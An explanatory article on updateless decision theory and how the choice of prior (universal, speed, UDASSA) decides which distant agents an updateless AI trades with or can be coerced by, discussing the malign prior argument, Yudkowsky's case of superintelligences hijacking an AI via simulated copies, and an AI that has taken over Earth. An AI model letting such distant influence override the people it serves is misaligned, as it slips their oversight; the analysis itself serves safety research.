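# How the weighting of possible computations decides which distant agents an updateless AI trades with or defers to

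## Updateless choice and why it needs a weight for every computation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world. In most versions, the agent updates its beliefs based on what it observes, then takes the action with the best expected result. In updateless decision theory, the agent instead chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it could ever make, and judges that policy by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the later work on it also appeared.

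The same decision procedure may run in more than one place, such as a brain, a simulation of that brain, and a predictor's model of it. It gives the same output in all of them, including any in universes that no signal from ours could reach. An agent that takes this into account has to decide how much each place counts. A rule that gives each possible computation a weight in the agent's decisions is called a measure, and the choice of measure largely determines which distant agents an updateless agent will bargain with and which could coerce it.

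### Universes as programs

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm receives one string of bits, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return another string, its decision. Any program that calls the algorithm as a subroutine with that input gets that decision back, and so does any program that instead calls different code that always gives the same answers. A physical universe can also be described as a program, which starts with the laws of physics and an initial state and computes what follows step by step. When a brain or machine in that universe goes through the agent's reasoning, the program has in effect called the agent.

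One way to compare universes is by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces each one. Some of these programs are very short. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, collects programs for it of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes. The lengths differ because the programs are written in different languages. This dependence on the choice of language (in theory, of "universal machine") is a known limitation of every measure built on description length.

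The agent does not know which program it is in. Dai's answer is to give it preferences over all the programs it might be in. If what it wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, those preferences come down to a weight w(p) for each program p and a utility U for the way the program runs. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ w(p) × U(p, π),

where the sum runs over all the programs and U(p, π) is the utility of p's run when the agent follows π. The updateless rule is to adopt the policy with the highest V. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the procedure in two stages. The agent scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, and when an input does arrive it only has to look up what the winning mapping prescribes.

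No real agent could work out how every program runs, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" module that assigns probabilities to the ways the programs might run, and leaves open how to build one.

Dai's first version scored single actions, and later versions scored whole policies to fix a flaw. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the flaw with a game. An experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that scores each action separately can settle on $10 if it expects its counterpart to say $10. An agent that scores policies sees that saying $20 either way pays more than any other policy.

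### What an updating agent does differently

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary and very reliable predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

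In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so the updateless agent pays. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives tails a probability of zero, compares $0 with $100 and refuses.

Agents that follow either of the two leading theories of choice refuse to pay here. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for. As LessWrong's entry points out, agents of both kinds would gladly have promised to pay if asked early enough. For the causal agent, this means before Omega examined it, because only then does the promise affect the prediction. The updateless agent behaves as if it had already made every such promise it would have wanted to make.

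An updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy is to report the share of red balls among those still in the urn: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. A Bayesian reasoner would give the same numbers. The formula for V shows why. Suppose a program never gives the agent a certain observation, and nothing in its run depends on what the agent would do on seeing it. That program then adds the same amount to V whatever the policy prescribes for that observation, so it doesn't affect which response is best. The remaining programs keep their original relative weights, as they would under Bayesian updating.

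Updating and updateless agents choose differently when something in one program depends on what the agent would do after an observation that occurs only in another program. For example, Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would do after seeing heads, and someone in another universe might predict the agent's choice and act on the prediction. An updating agent that takes only one universe to be real stops counting the tails branch or the other universe once its observations rule it out. An updateless agent keeps each at its original weight. In the mugging, it pays as long as the tails branch weighs more than a hundredth as much as the heads branch, and seeing heads doesn't change that ratio.

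So the starting weights matter more here than they do in ordinary prediction. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves a bound for a predictor that mixes many hypotheses and updates their weights as data arrive. Its total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mix by no more than the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. Giving the true hypothesis a starting weight of one in a million therefore adds at most about 20 bits to the total loss, however long the sequence runs. An updateless agent has no comparable guarantee in its dealings with distant predictors. If it gives a predictor's universe a millionth of the proper starting weight, it will undervalue every favour it might get there by a factor of a million, and no later observation will correct the error.

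*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an essay critical of the theory, argues that an agent acting on a sufficiently mistaken prior may follow a foolish policy forever. It also says that the theory's supporters disagree about how far back the agent's imagined promises should reach. On the strongest view, they go back to before the agent existed, when it knew only what pure reason could tell it. The essay argues for starting once the agent knows the basic facts about its universe, and casts doubt on whether an agent should have preferences about a multiverse of mathematical objects. The starting point greatly affects behaviour, because an agent that starts with those facts and believes that only one universe is real has already ruled out most of the distant agents it might otherwise trade with or defer to.

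Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, by contrast, recommends having preferences over all mathematical structures by default, because we cannot rule out that all of them exist. Even the computable structures correspond to infinitely many programs, and equal positive weights on all of those programs would add up to infinity. Some programs must therefore weigh less than others, so we need a way to decide which.

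Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, interprets such weights in two ways. They can be beliefs about which world is real or which one the agent is in, or they can be how much the agent cares about each world, if all the worlds are real. The sum is the same under both interpretations, because each weight appears in it only multiplied by a utility.

### How a distant agent gets a grip on the decision

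Agents that cannot communicate can still trade. In acausal trade, each of two agents does something the other wants because it predicts the other's choice or knows that their choices are correlated. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* gives a toy case in which one agent's goals require running time and the other's require storage space, and neither knows beforehand which kind of universe it will run in. Suppose the agent that wants time finds itself in a universe with plenty of space but little time, where it can produce either 1 unit of value for itself or 10 for the other agent. The other agent is in the reverse situation in another universe. If each uses its universe for the other's goals, on condition that it predicts the other would do the same, each gives up 1 unit and gets 10.

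The agent can't count on taking the 10 and keeping the 1, because the partner is predicting its actual policy, including any plan to back out at the last moment. This safeguard is only as reliable as the prediction, and according to LessWrong's entry, the trade fails if either side isn't intelligent enough to model the other. The agent doesn't need proof that a partner exists, since it can scale its favours to the probability that one does.

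Simulation influence, a less friendly method, changes an agent's choices by running copies of it and deciding what happens to them. The copies run in the simulating universe, and the agent being influenced lives in the target universe. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky considers an AI built to serve whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives, which its designers take to mean themselves. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of that AI and feeds them similar keystrokes. The AI cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, and the most likely cause of its keystrokes is now the superintelligence. Simulations might also serve human ends by persuading an AI that has taken over the Earth to leave humanity alive, an idea that *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces to a 2007 mailing-list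 message by Rolf Nelson.

In Yudkowsky's case, the simulators influence an agent that reasons about where it probably is. An updateless agent does not need to do this, because it chooses one policy for the original and all the copies, based on the sum of what that policy leads to in both universes. The simulators influence that choice through the part of the sum they control. Running more copies helps them only if it raises the weight of those computations or the amount of value at stake in them.

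The same bookkeeping covers trade, simulation and Omega's coin. Take two policies that differ only in whether the agent obliges some distant party. Switching from refusing to obliging changes that party's universe's contribution to V by the product of three numbers:

pull = weight × stakes × dependence.

The weight is the measure's value for that universe. The stakes are how much better it is, by the agent's own values, if the distant party does the favour than if it doesn't. Dependence is how much more likely the distant party is to do the favour if the agent's policy is to oblige. The agent compares the pull with its loss from obliging, multiplied by the weight of the universe where it bears that loss.

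In counterfactual mugging, the two branches have equal weight, the prize is $10,000 and paying costs $100, so the agent should pay whenever dependence is above 0.01. Omega's predictions can be only slightly better than chance. For example, if Omega expected payment from 51 in every 100 agents who would pay and 49 in every 100 who would not, dependence would be 0.02, and the expected gain from paying would be twice the expected cost.

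The product is zero if any factor is zero. A Game of Life grid in which nothing ever evolves may have enormous weight, but nobody there is modelling anyone, so dependence is zero and the grid has no influence on the agent's decisions. A universe full of excellent predictors who can't produce anything the agent values has no influence either. When people argue about which universes "dominate" an updateless agent's decisions, they are usually arguing about the first factor, sometimes including part of the second.

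### Three measures and three universes

The oldest candidate is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in the 1960s as a foundation for prediction. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives the prior of a string as the sum of 2^-L over all programs that print it, where L is a program's length in bits. Applied to universes, this gives a program of length L the weight 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

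The formula does not include running time, so its results can look odd. Xu notes that a program that repeats a step an enormous number of times may be shorter than one that repeats it less often, if the larger number is easier to write down. For example, "ten to the power of a hundred" takes less space than most thirty-digit numbers.

A speed prior reduces a program's weight for running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan and colleagues define a simpler variant in which a program of length L that takes t steps contributes 2^-L / t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the contribution, as does adding one bit. In their setting, t is the number of steps a program needs to print a given string. For a universe, t can be the number of steps needed to reach the events that matter to the decision.

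A third option multiplies a universe's simplicity weight by its resources, meaning the matter and energy its inhabitants could use. One can regard this as a different measure, or as the universal prior multiplied by the stakes, assuming that the amount of what the agent values grows in proportion to resources.

How far apart do these take an agent? Here are three invented universes, with every figure relative to our own.

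| Universe | Description length | Running time | Usable resources | Universal prior | Simple speed prior | Universal prior × resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 20 bits shorter | 10^12 | 1 | about 10^6 | about 10^-6 | about 10^6 |
| F | 10 bits longer | 10^-6 | 1 | about 10^-3 | about 980 | about 10^-3 |
| R | equal | 10^9 | 10^9 | 1 | 10^-9 | 10^9 |

Universe S takes 20 fewer bits to specify than ours, so the universal prior gives it 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of our universe. The speed prior also divides by S's running time of 10^12, which leaves about a millionth. F takes ten more bits than ours, which divides its weight by 1,024, but it runs a million times faster, so its weight under the speed prior is about 980 times ours. R is as simple as our universe and a billion times richer, but neither prior counts richness, and the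 speed prior gives R a low weight because of its long running time.

The universe with the most weight is therefore S under simplicity, F under speed, and R under simplicity times resources. Suppose the inhabitants of each universe can predict the agent equally well and, in the first two columns, have equally valuable favours to offer. An agent using the universal prior should then give up one unit of value at home for anything more than a millionth of a unit, reliably delivered, in S. An agent using the simple speed prior should want about a million units from S before giving up one, even though the physics of S and the character of its inhabitants are the same in both cases.

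The table deliberately treats location costs as equal everywhere and the predictors as equally good. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that the shortest program for what one person observes has to include a pointer to that person as well as the laws of nature. The location cost is the number of bits in that pointer. If S's inhabitants could predict the agent only weakly, with a dependence of one in ten million compared with one for R's inhabitants, R would influence the agent's choice ten times as much as S even under the plain universal prior.

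Small changes to a formula also matter. If the speed prior is multiplied by resources, R's billionfold resources exactly cancel its billionfold running time, so R scores the same as our own universe, while F stays ahead at about 980. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original speed prior gives each program a weight of 2^-2L / t, up to a constant factor, so length counts twice. On that formula, S scores about 1.1 and F about 0.95. Both are almost level with our own universe, and the unspecified constant factor could put either of them ahead.

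## Weighting by simplicity: the case that simple universes dominate

The universal prior ignores running time, so a universe with a short program keeps its full weight even if nothing of interest happens in it for the first trillion trillion steps. In the 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this to argue that some very short programs produce universes with inhabitants who could control much of what the universal prior predicts. People usually call this the malign prior argument. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains it at greater length and adds numerical estimates.

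Both posts are about prediction, but they matter for updateless choice because an agent that uses the universal prior gives those universes the same enormous weights when it picks a policy.

### From short programs to simulators

Suppose, as Christiano does, that people record a camera's output as a string of bits, use the universal prior to predict the next bits, and base economically important decisions on the prediction. (Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, so the setting is idealised.) Every program that reproduces the recording so far contributes to the prediction in proportion to 2^-L, where L is the program's length in bits. One such program computes our universe from its beginning and then reads off the camera's data. The laws of physics may take few bits to specify, but the instructions for reading off the data are long because they have to locate one camera on one planet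 and specify how it encodes images.

Another program computes a different universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours, and reads off their copy of the data. This indirect program can be shorter than one that computes our universe directly. Xu's analogy is a made-up programming language, python^10, in which a programmer has to type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in python^10 is to type each letter of the command "exec" ten times, and then put the real program in quotation marks, in ordinary Python.

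The detour is short only if the simulators' universe has a short description. Christiano expects that Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a small table of rules, need only two to four internal states to produce a rich physics in which life can arise. Xu estimates that the Game of Life needs about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that fits in an eight-by-eight square, and 2 for a procedure that reads out data, such as recording one cell at fixed intervals. Xu puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu's reference points, a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, are both very far from intelligent life.

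The program doesn't have to describe the inhabitants, because they evolve as it runs. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so the program can run for as long as evolution takes. Agents with almost any goals have reason to gather resources, so the longer the universe runs, the more of it they are likely to control. Eventually some of them work out their universe's physics and notice that it is simple. They can then infer that anyone elsewhere who consults the universal prior gives weight to what happens in their universe. If they could steer those people's decisions, they would gain influence over resources they could never physically reach.

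Most civilisations may have no interest in this. Christiano accounts for that reluctance in bits. If only one civilisation in a thousand tries it, the universes where it happens have a thousandth of the weight, which is equivalent to making the program about 10 bits longer. Ten bits is small compared with the full description of a camera's data, but it would decide between programs of nearly equal length.

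The simulators next have to learn which data to reproduce, which requires copying the people who consult the prior, along with much of their history. This computing does not lower the simulators' weight in the prior, but it uses resources they could devote to things they value more directly. Xu lists this as an objection to the argument. The reply is that the amount of work is fairly fixed and can serve many universes, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. Christiano suggests that a civilisation might spend a billion billion years on the research and regard that as a tiny fraction of its effort.

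The simulators then write the camera's data in the part of their universe that a short program would be most likely to read. Critics dispute whether they could find and control such a place. At first the simulators write accurate data, because a single wrong bit rules a program out. At an important moment they change the data to favour the decision they want. One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then misleads must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, so the second should get more weight. Xu replies that the simulators decide to switch, so the switch isn't part of the program, which contains only the physics, the starting state and the read-out rule.

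The simulators have an advantage over the direct program because they can choose which data to copy. The direct program needs bits to pick out this camera from everything else in the universe. The simulators copy only data that somebody uses to make an important decision, and only where that person uses a version of the prior under which the simulators' own universe is simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough. Ignoring the rest lets the simulators concentrate their efforts by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Xu also guesses that the observations leading up to such a decision contain at least a million bytes of information, so a few hundred bytes for the simulators' universe add almost nothing to the total.

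Christiano thinks simulators plausibly start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior on programs that do anything interesting. A program that has to single out one camera may start with much less. Christiano concludes that simulators are probably the largest component of the prior whenever somebody uses it for a decision that matters.

These figures are all guesses, but the argument could still hold if they were far off, because it needs only one universe that qualifies. Disagreement among simulators wouldn't necessarily protect the predictor either. Suppose there are a hundred universes of equal weight, and the simulators in each want a different outcome. Xu suggests that each group could act with a 1% chance, and so expect about a hundredth of the gains without competing with the others. Equal weights would be unusual anyway, since a universe only 20 bits simpler than its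 rivals outweighs a million of them.

### Dai's comparison of program lengths

Christiano and Xu rely on the simulators' universe being very simple. Dai gives a version of the argument in which the physics of that universe is no simpler than the target's. Dai wrote it in reply to a post in which Wyeth had rejected the argument, and Wyeth (2025) later quoted it at length in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*.

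Dai supposes that the target universe and the simulating universe obey the same laws and may differ only in their starting conditions. Write K(x) for the description length of x, counting only the bits still needed once the earlier items are known. The shortest program for the real observer's data then has length

K(physics) + K(target's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the observer),

and the shortest program for a copy's data has length

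K(physics) + K(simulators' starting conditions) + K(pointer to the copy).

The first terms are identical. The second terms should be about equal, because the starting conditions don't have to describe the simulators, whose civilisation and machines develop as the physics runs. The pointers should also be of similar length. If each universe has N places where an observer could be, singling out any one of them takes about log₂ N bits. A single copy therefore weighs about as much as the original.

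If the simulators run a trillion copies, each with its own program, the weights of those programs add up, so together the copies weigh about a trillion times as much as the original. Because a trillion is roughly 2^40, the original would weigh as much as all the copies together only if each copy's program were about 40 bits longer than the original's.

It takes 40 bits to specify one of a trillion copies, but these aren't necessarily extra bits compared with the original, whose pointer must also specify one of the universe's many planets. The comparison depends on how many of the N places the copies fill. Dai stipulates that the simulators have colonised their universe and that each copy is something like a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots (microscopic robots) ready to alter crucial events, so a trillion copies fill a trillion places. If the simulators instead packed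 all the copies into a computer that filled one place, the program for each copy would need the bits for that place and then 40 more, and the trillion copies together would weigh no more than the original.

The comparison also depends on how often civilisations become simulators. Dai assumes that civilisations that reach the target's stage of development are fairly likely to build such simulations later, so simulating universes as a group weigh not much less than target universes as a group. Even if only one civilisation in a million becomes a simulator, there are on average a million copies for every original, provided that each simulator runs a trillion copies and spreads them evenly over all the civilisations at the earlier stage. Everything else being equal, the copies outnumber the originals as long as more than one civilisation in a trillion becomes a simulator.

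According to Dai, the lead doesn't have to shrink with time either. After altering events in one copy, the simulators can shut it down and use the same resources to start another from the undisturbed history, so there will always be fresh copies of an observer who has never noticed anything odd. Critics disagree about how much such an observer should learn from a long uneventful past.

Wyeth also considers simulators whose physics differs from the target's. The comparison then depends on whether the simulators' laws take more bits to specify than a pointer to one decision-maker in the target universe. Most places in a universe are in empty space or inside stars and dust clouds, and a direct program needs bits to exclude them. Simulators are interested only in decision-makers, so a program that goes through them doesn't need most of the pointer's bits.

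Wyeth now sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, because the simulating universe has to meet many conditions. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power, must care very much about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. They probably have to appear fairly early, because a pointer to a very late moment can be long.

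Xu is less worried about lateness, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Both points are correct, but for different moments. A typical moment among the first 10^100 steps of a universe takes about 330 bits to write down, while step 10^100 itself takes only a handful of symbols. Simulators can choose to run their copies at moments with short descriptions, but an observer who happens to live at some date can't choose that date.

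### Observers who are easy to point to

People were writing about location cost well before these arguments about simulators. In the late 1990s Dai proposed using the universal prior to answer the question "which observer am I?" He did so on the everything-list, a mailing list for discussing theories in which every possible universe exists. The wiki page *UDASSA* traces the history and explains the name, which stands for "universal distribution" (the universal prior) plus "absolute self-selection assumption".

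The programmer Hal Finney was among the first to write the view up. As Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, puts it, every pattern of information has a measure, equal to the fraction of all possible input programs that output it. The patterns include single moments of an observer's experience, and you should expect to be one with a high measure. Finney suspects that most of an observer's measure comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. By the rule of thumb in *Summary of UDASSA*, a longer version of the same text, an observer inside a universe has a weight of about

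2^-(bits for the universe + bits for the location).

Christiano independently reached the same view. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (Christiano 2011) describes the usual practice as weighting universes by simplicity and then weighting the observers in each by some other rule, such as a head count. Christiano instead applies simplicity once, to the experience itself, whose shortest description will normally consist of a universe and a pointer to the experience within it.

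Copies add weight on this view because each one is another thing to point to, but a new copy doesn't always add a full share. Christiano imagines a computer two atoms thick that is running a simulated brain and splits down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick. The number of copies doubles, but each takes one more bit to pick out, which halves its weight, so the total stays the same. The same arithmetic applies to the simulators who pack a trillion copies into one place.

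Weighting by simplicity can have peculiar consequences, such as giving identical people different weights. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a million identical people having identical experiences in numbered rooms, where the pointer to each person is the room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010). Each extra digit halves the weight, so the person in room 1 gets eight times as much weight as the person in room 10.

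Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, recalls a friend who believes the theory remarking that when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, this was surely a great benefit to our souls. The remark makes sense on the theory because "find the hottest object" is a short instruction, and a few more bits are enough to locate anybody nearby. If the landmark shortens the descriptions of the people around it by 10 bits, their weight rises about a thousandfold, though nothing else in their lives has changed.

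Matolcsi finds this way of weighing moments "very wacky" but has no good replacement for it. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated copies of an observer and infinitely many unsimulated ones, in which case it is meaningless to say that one kind is more numerous. If the weights fall fast enough as the pointer gets longer, their sum is finite, so the two kinds can be compared by total weight.

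Matolcsi thinks the malign prior argument doesn't need the universal prior. Suppose humanity asks an AI that forecasts the results of decisions whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands. If simulators somewhere run millions of copies of that AI at exactly this moment, using little compute for each, the AI may conclude that it is probably one of the copies and forecast whatever the simulators would arrange for it to see. Those simulators rely on running many copies, as Dai's do. With the universal prior, Matolcsi points out, they may need only one copy, provided it runs at a very easily described place in a very simple universe. By the formula above, a copy in a place whose pointer is 40 bits shorter gets as much weight as a trillion copies in ordinary places. Christiano's post suggests one such place. If a grid universe starts with a single live cell, the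 position of that cell takes hardly any bits to specify.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what this measure implies about observers. The shortest program is assumed to build a world and then find the observer in it, but some shorter program might use the same bits for both. Even Christiano, in conversation with Carlsmith, declined to endorse this two-part picture in any straightforward sense.

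If the program does have two parts, nobody knows how the shortest pointer works. It could be a set of coordinates in space and time, in which case a mind that runs on thicker wires would weigh more, because a bigger computer covers more coordinates. It could instead pick one computer from all the computers, and then the thickness of the wires would make no difference. Or it could draw an observer at random from the universe's population. In that case, once copies made up most of the population, running more of them would gain the simulators almost nothing, and Dai's trillion would count for much less than it seems to.

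Carlsmith describes working out what the measure implies as wild guessing, and this is hard to dismiss because small errors in length produce large errors in weight. Misjudging the length of a pointer by 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, changes the observer's estimated weight by a factor of about a million.

### Where an updateless agent would look for partners

Dai eventually gave up UDASSA for updateless decision theory. An updateless agent doesn't ask which observer it is, but it can still take its weights from the universal prior. It can weight whole universes by their simplicity and treat everything inside each universe alike. Or it can follow UDASSA and also give less weight to places that take longer descriptions to locate, so that a benefit to somebody beside a landmark counts for more than the same benefit elsewhere.

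If a possible partner's universe takes 30 fewer bits to specify than ours, it gets about a billion times the weight. If the partner can also deliver its favours at a place that takes 10 fewer bits to specify than the agent's own surroundings, the UDASSA version multiplies this by another thousand, to about a trillion. Even if the partner predicts so badly that a policy of obliging it raises the chance of the favour by only one in a million, the agent should still be willing to give up anything less than a million units of value at home for a favour worth one unit there. A perfect predictor in an ordinary part of a universe as complex as ours could ask for at most one unit in exchange for the same favour.

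A trading partner of an updateless agent only has to predict the agent's policy to some extent and produce, in its own universe, something the agent values. It may not need to run a copy of the agent. The simulators that Christiano and Xu describe must instead reproduce a data stream exactly and put it where a short program can read it. The objections about reading out data therefore weaken the case for simple universes much less here than in the debate about prediction.

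An updateless agent that learns its own physics is more complicated than its partner's still has just as much reason to trade with or defer to that partner. The agent's values can weaken that reason, since a simple universe may have little to offer. A civilisation in the Game of Life could run happy simulated minds, which would matter to an agent that values minds wherever they run, but it has nothing to give an agent that cares only about what happens to the physical Earth.

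The weighting also depends a good deal on the choice of universal machine. Finney thought the universal prior a natural choice partly because versions built on different machines differ by at most a constant factor. But a constant of 30 bits is a factor of about a billion, which can persist in every bargain an updateless agent considers. Two agents that both weight by simplicity but use different machines could rank quite different civilisations highest.

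Each of them would still rank its potential partners in the same way. Among partners that predict equally well and offer equally valuable favours, a follower of UDASSA adds the bits needed to specify the universe to the bits needed to specify the place within it, and ranks the smallest total first. Civilisations rank highest if their universes have very short laws and they trade at an easily specified place or time, such as beside the first live cell of their grid or at the 10^100th step of its history.

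## Weighting by computing time: the case that cheaply run universes dominate

Under the universal prior, a universe loses no weight for having to run for 10^100 steps before anyone in it can trade. Schmidhuber objected to this in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), two years before he published the paper usually cited for the speed prior. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who wants to compute every possible universe on one machine. Some of the programs never stop, so the programmer can't run them one after another and has to divide the machine's time among them. Schmidhuber works out the fastest way to do this and bases each universe's weight on the resulting schedule.

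### A schedule for running every universe

The schedule, which Schmidhuber calls FAST, adapts a search method devised by Leonid Levin. In each phase i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, every program whose length L is at most i bits runs from its beginning for 2^(i-L) steps. In phase 8, for example, a 3-bit program gets 32 steps and an 8-bit program gets one. In phase 10, they get 128 and 4. Each phase reruns the previous phase's programs for twice as many steps, so the repetition only about doubles the total computing time.

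The machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. For such programs, the fractions 2^-L add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. A program of length L that needs t steps to produce an output first does so when 2^(i-L) is at least t, which happens in phase L + log₂ t, rounded up. By then the machine has spent roughly 2^(L+1) × t steps across all programs. A universe therefore runs more slowly under FAST than alone, but the slowdown depends on the length of its program and doesn't grow with its history.

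Schmidhuber then postulates that everything the schedule can't compute within time t has a total weight inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half the weight of the one before, and phase i gets 2^-i. An observer inside a universe can't tell which phase is running, but can assume that the Great Programmer has limited resources and that very late phases are very unlikely. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber compares this with the files on an ordinary computer, most of which take a few microseconds to compute, while some take seconds and very few take days.

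This reasoning supports giving late phases less weight, but it doesn't single out 1/t, since 1/t² would also make them unlikely. It also assumes that someone runs the universes on limited computing resources. If all computable universes simply exist, nobody runs them and no resources are scarce. An agent could still weight universes by computing time, but the weights would only express how much it cares about each one.

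### The weight of one program

Within each phase, a program gets a fraction 2^-L of the phase's weight, which matches its share of the time. If it first finishes in phase i, it collects 2^-i × 2^-L from that phase, half as much from the next, a quarter as much from the one after, and so on. The total is 2 × 2^-i × 2^-L. Substituting L + log₂ t for i gives, up to a constant factor,

weight ≈ 2^-L × 2^-L / t = 2^-2L / t.

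Filan and colleagues prove this formula, and their proof implies that the constant is between 1 and 2, depending on how much rounding adds to the phase number.

A lottery that Schmidhuber describes shows why a program's length counts against it twice. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, the machine gets 2^i steps. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, you toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the remaining time. A long program is unlikely because the coin has to produce every bit of it. Reading those bits also uses up most of the time, so the program rarely finishes unless the first series of tosses was unusually long.

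Filan and colleagues' simpler variant keeps the penalty for running time but drops the extra penalty for program length. Every program that has produced the output by phase i contributes the full 2^-i, so a program of L bits that takes t steps gets a total weight of about 2^-L / t. For example, a 3-bit program that needs 100 steps and an 8-bit program that needs 4 both first finish in phase 10. The variant's formula gives the short program only about 1.3 times the weight of the long one. Schmidhuber's original gives it 32 times the weight, because its share of each phase is 32 times as large.

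In the original, an extra bit of length therefore lowers a program's weight as much as quadrupling its running time, rather than doubling it, so the original nearly produces a tie in the opening example. The 20 bits that S saves are equivalent to a factor of 2^40 in running time, which almost exactly offsets its longer run, and F's ten extra bits offset its speed in the same way.

Rounding to whole phases usually removes even the small differences, so that all three universes weigh the same. Depending on where our universe's running time falls between two powers of two, S weighs either as much as ours or twice as much, and F weighs either as much or half as much. An agent that uses Schmidhuber's measure should therefore give up one unit of value at home for about one unit in S or F. With the variant, it should give up that unit for a thousandth of a unit in F.

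Unlike the universal prior, both measures are computable. Filan and colleagues show that computing the original takes time exponential in the length of the string, that computing their variant takes doubly exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time. Under both measures, if a program's running time grows faster than that of the fastest correct program, its share of the weight falls to zero as the data get longer. But a program that is always a thousand times slower than the fastest one keeps a share, and simulators might be able to limit their slowdown to a constant factor like this.

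### What a copy costs

The simulators in Christiano's argument make their copies only late in their universe's history. Under a speed prior, a program that reads off a copy's experiences loses weight for the time it takes to compute everything that happened in the simulating universe before the copy appeared. Suppose that history took 10^120 operations, a rough figure for a universe as large and old as ours. Dividing the weight by 10^120 has the same effect as making the program about 399 bits longer in the simpler variant, or about 199 bits longer in the original.

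The simulated copy loses weight only because it appears late. Simulating it adds no further penalty, because a program that updates every part of a universe at every step uses as much computing time on a cloud of dust as on a computer full of simulated people.

The target universe also has a history, so the outcome depends on the ratio between the amounts of computing the two histories take. In Dai's comparison, where both universes have the same laws, a trillion copies outweigh the original observer by a trillion to one. If the copies appear when the simulators' universe has done ten times as much computing as the original's had, their lead falls to a hundred billion to one. The simulators' history would have to take a trillion times as much computing as the original's to cancel the lead.

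Very late simulators lose far more. Under the universal prior, they could gain by running copies at an easily described moment such as step 10^100. An ordinary moment around step 10^20 takes about 66 bits to specify, and if each step of a universe takes only one operation, the simpler variant adds about 66 more for running time. Step 10^100 might take only 20 bits to specify, but its running time adds 332.

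Simulators who pack a trillion copies into one computer gain nothing under the simpler variant, as under the universal prior. Under the original formula, the 40 bits needed to pick out each copy count twice, so the trillion copies together weigh only a trillionth as much as a single copy that filled the computer. The simulators would do better to make one copy that is easy to pick out.

A speed prior also favors programs that leave out most of the universe. Schmidhuber writes that the likeliest instances of an observer A depend on "the fastest way of computing A", which may not involve computing any galaxies. Suppose a program could produce one person's experiences in 10^25 operations, compared with 10^120 for the universe's whole history. The shorter running time would offset about 316 bits, or 40 bytes, of program length. The program would then get more weight only if it were less than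 40 bytes longer than one that computes the whole universe and points to the person. Under the original speed prior, the limit is only 20 bytes. Listing a lifetime of experiences would take vastly more than either limit, so the program would need a very short rule for generating them.

A speed prior also doesn't exclude simulations within simulations. Schmidhuber notes that the inhabitants of a universe might run FAST themselves. If the time needed to compute their universe grows only in proportion to its age, the universes they simulate can run as fast as the originals, apart from a constant factor. These simulated universes would keep some of their weight however long the data ran, as would any program that is slower by a fixed factor.

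### Quantum computers as a test

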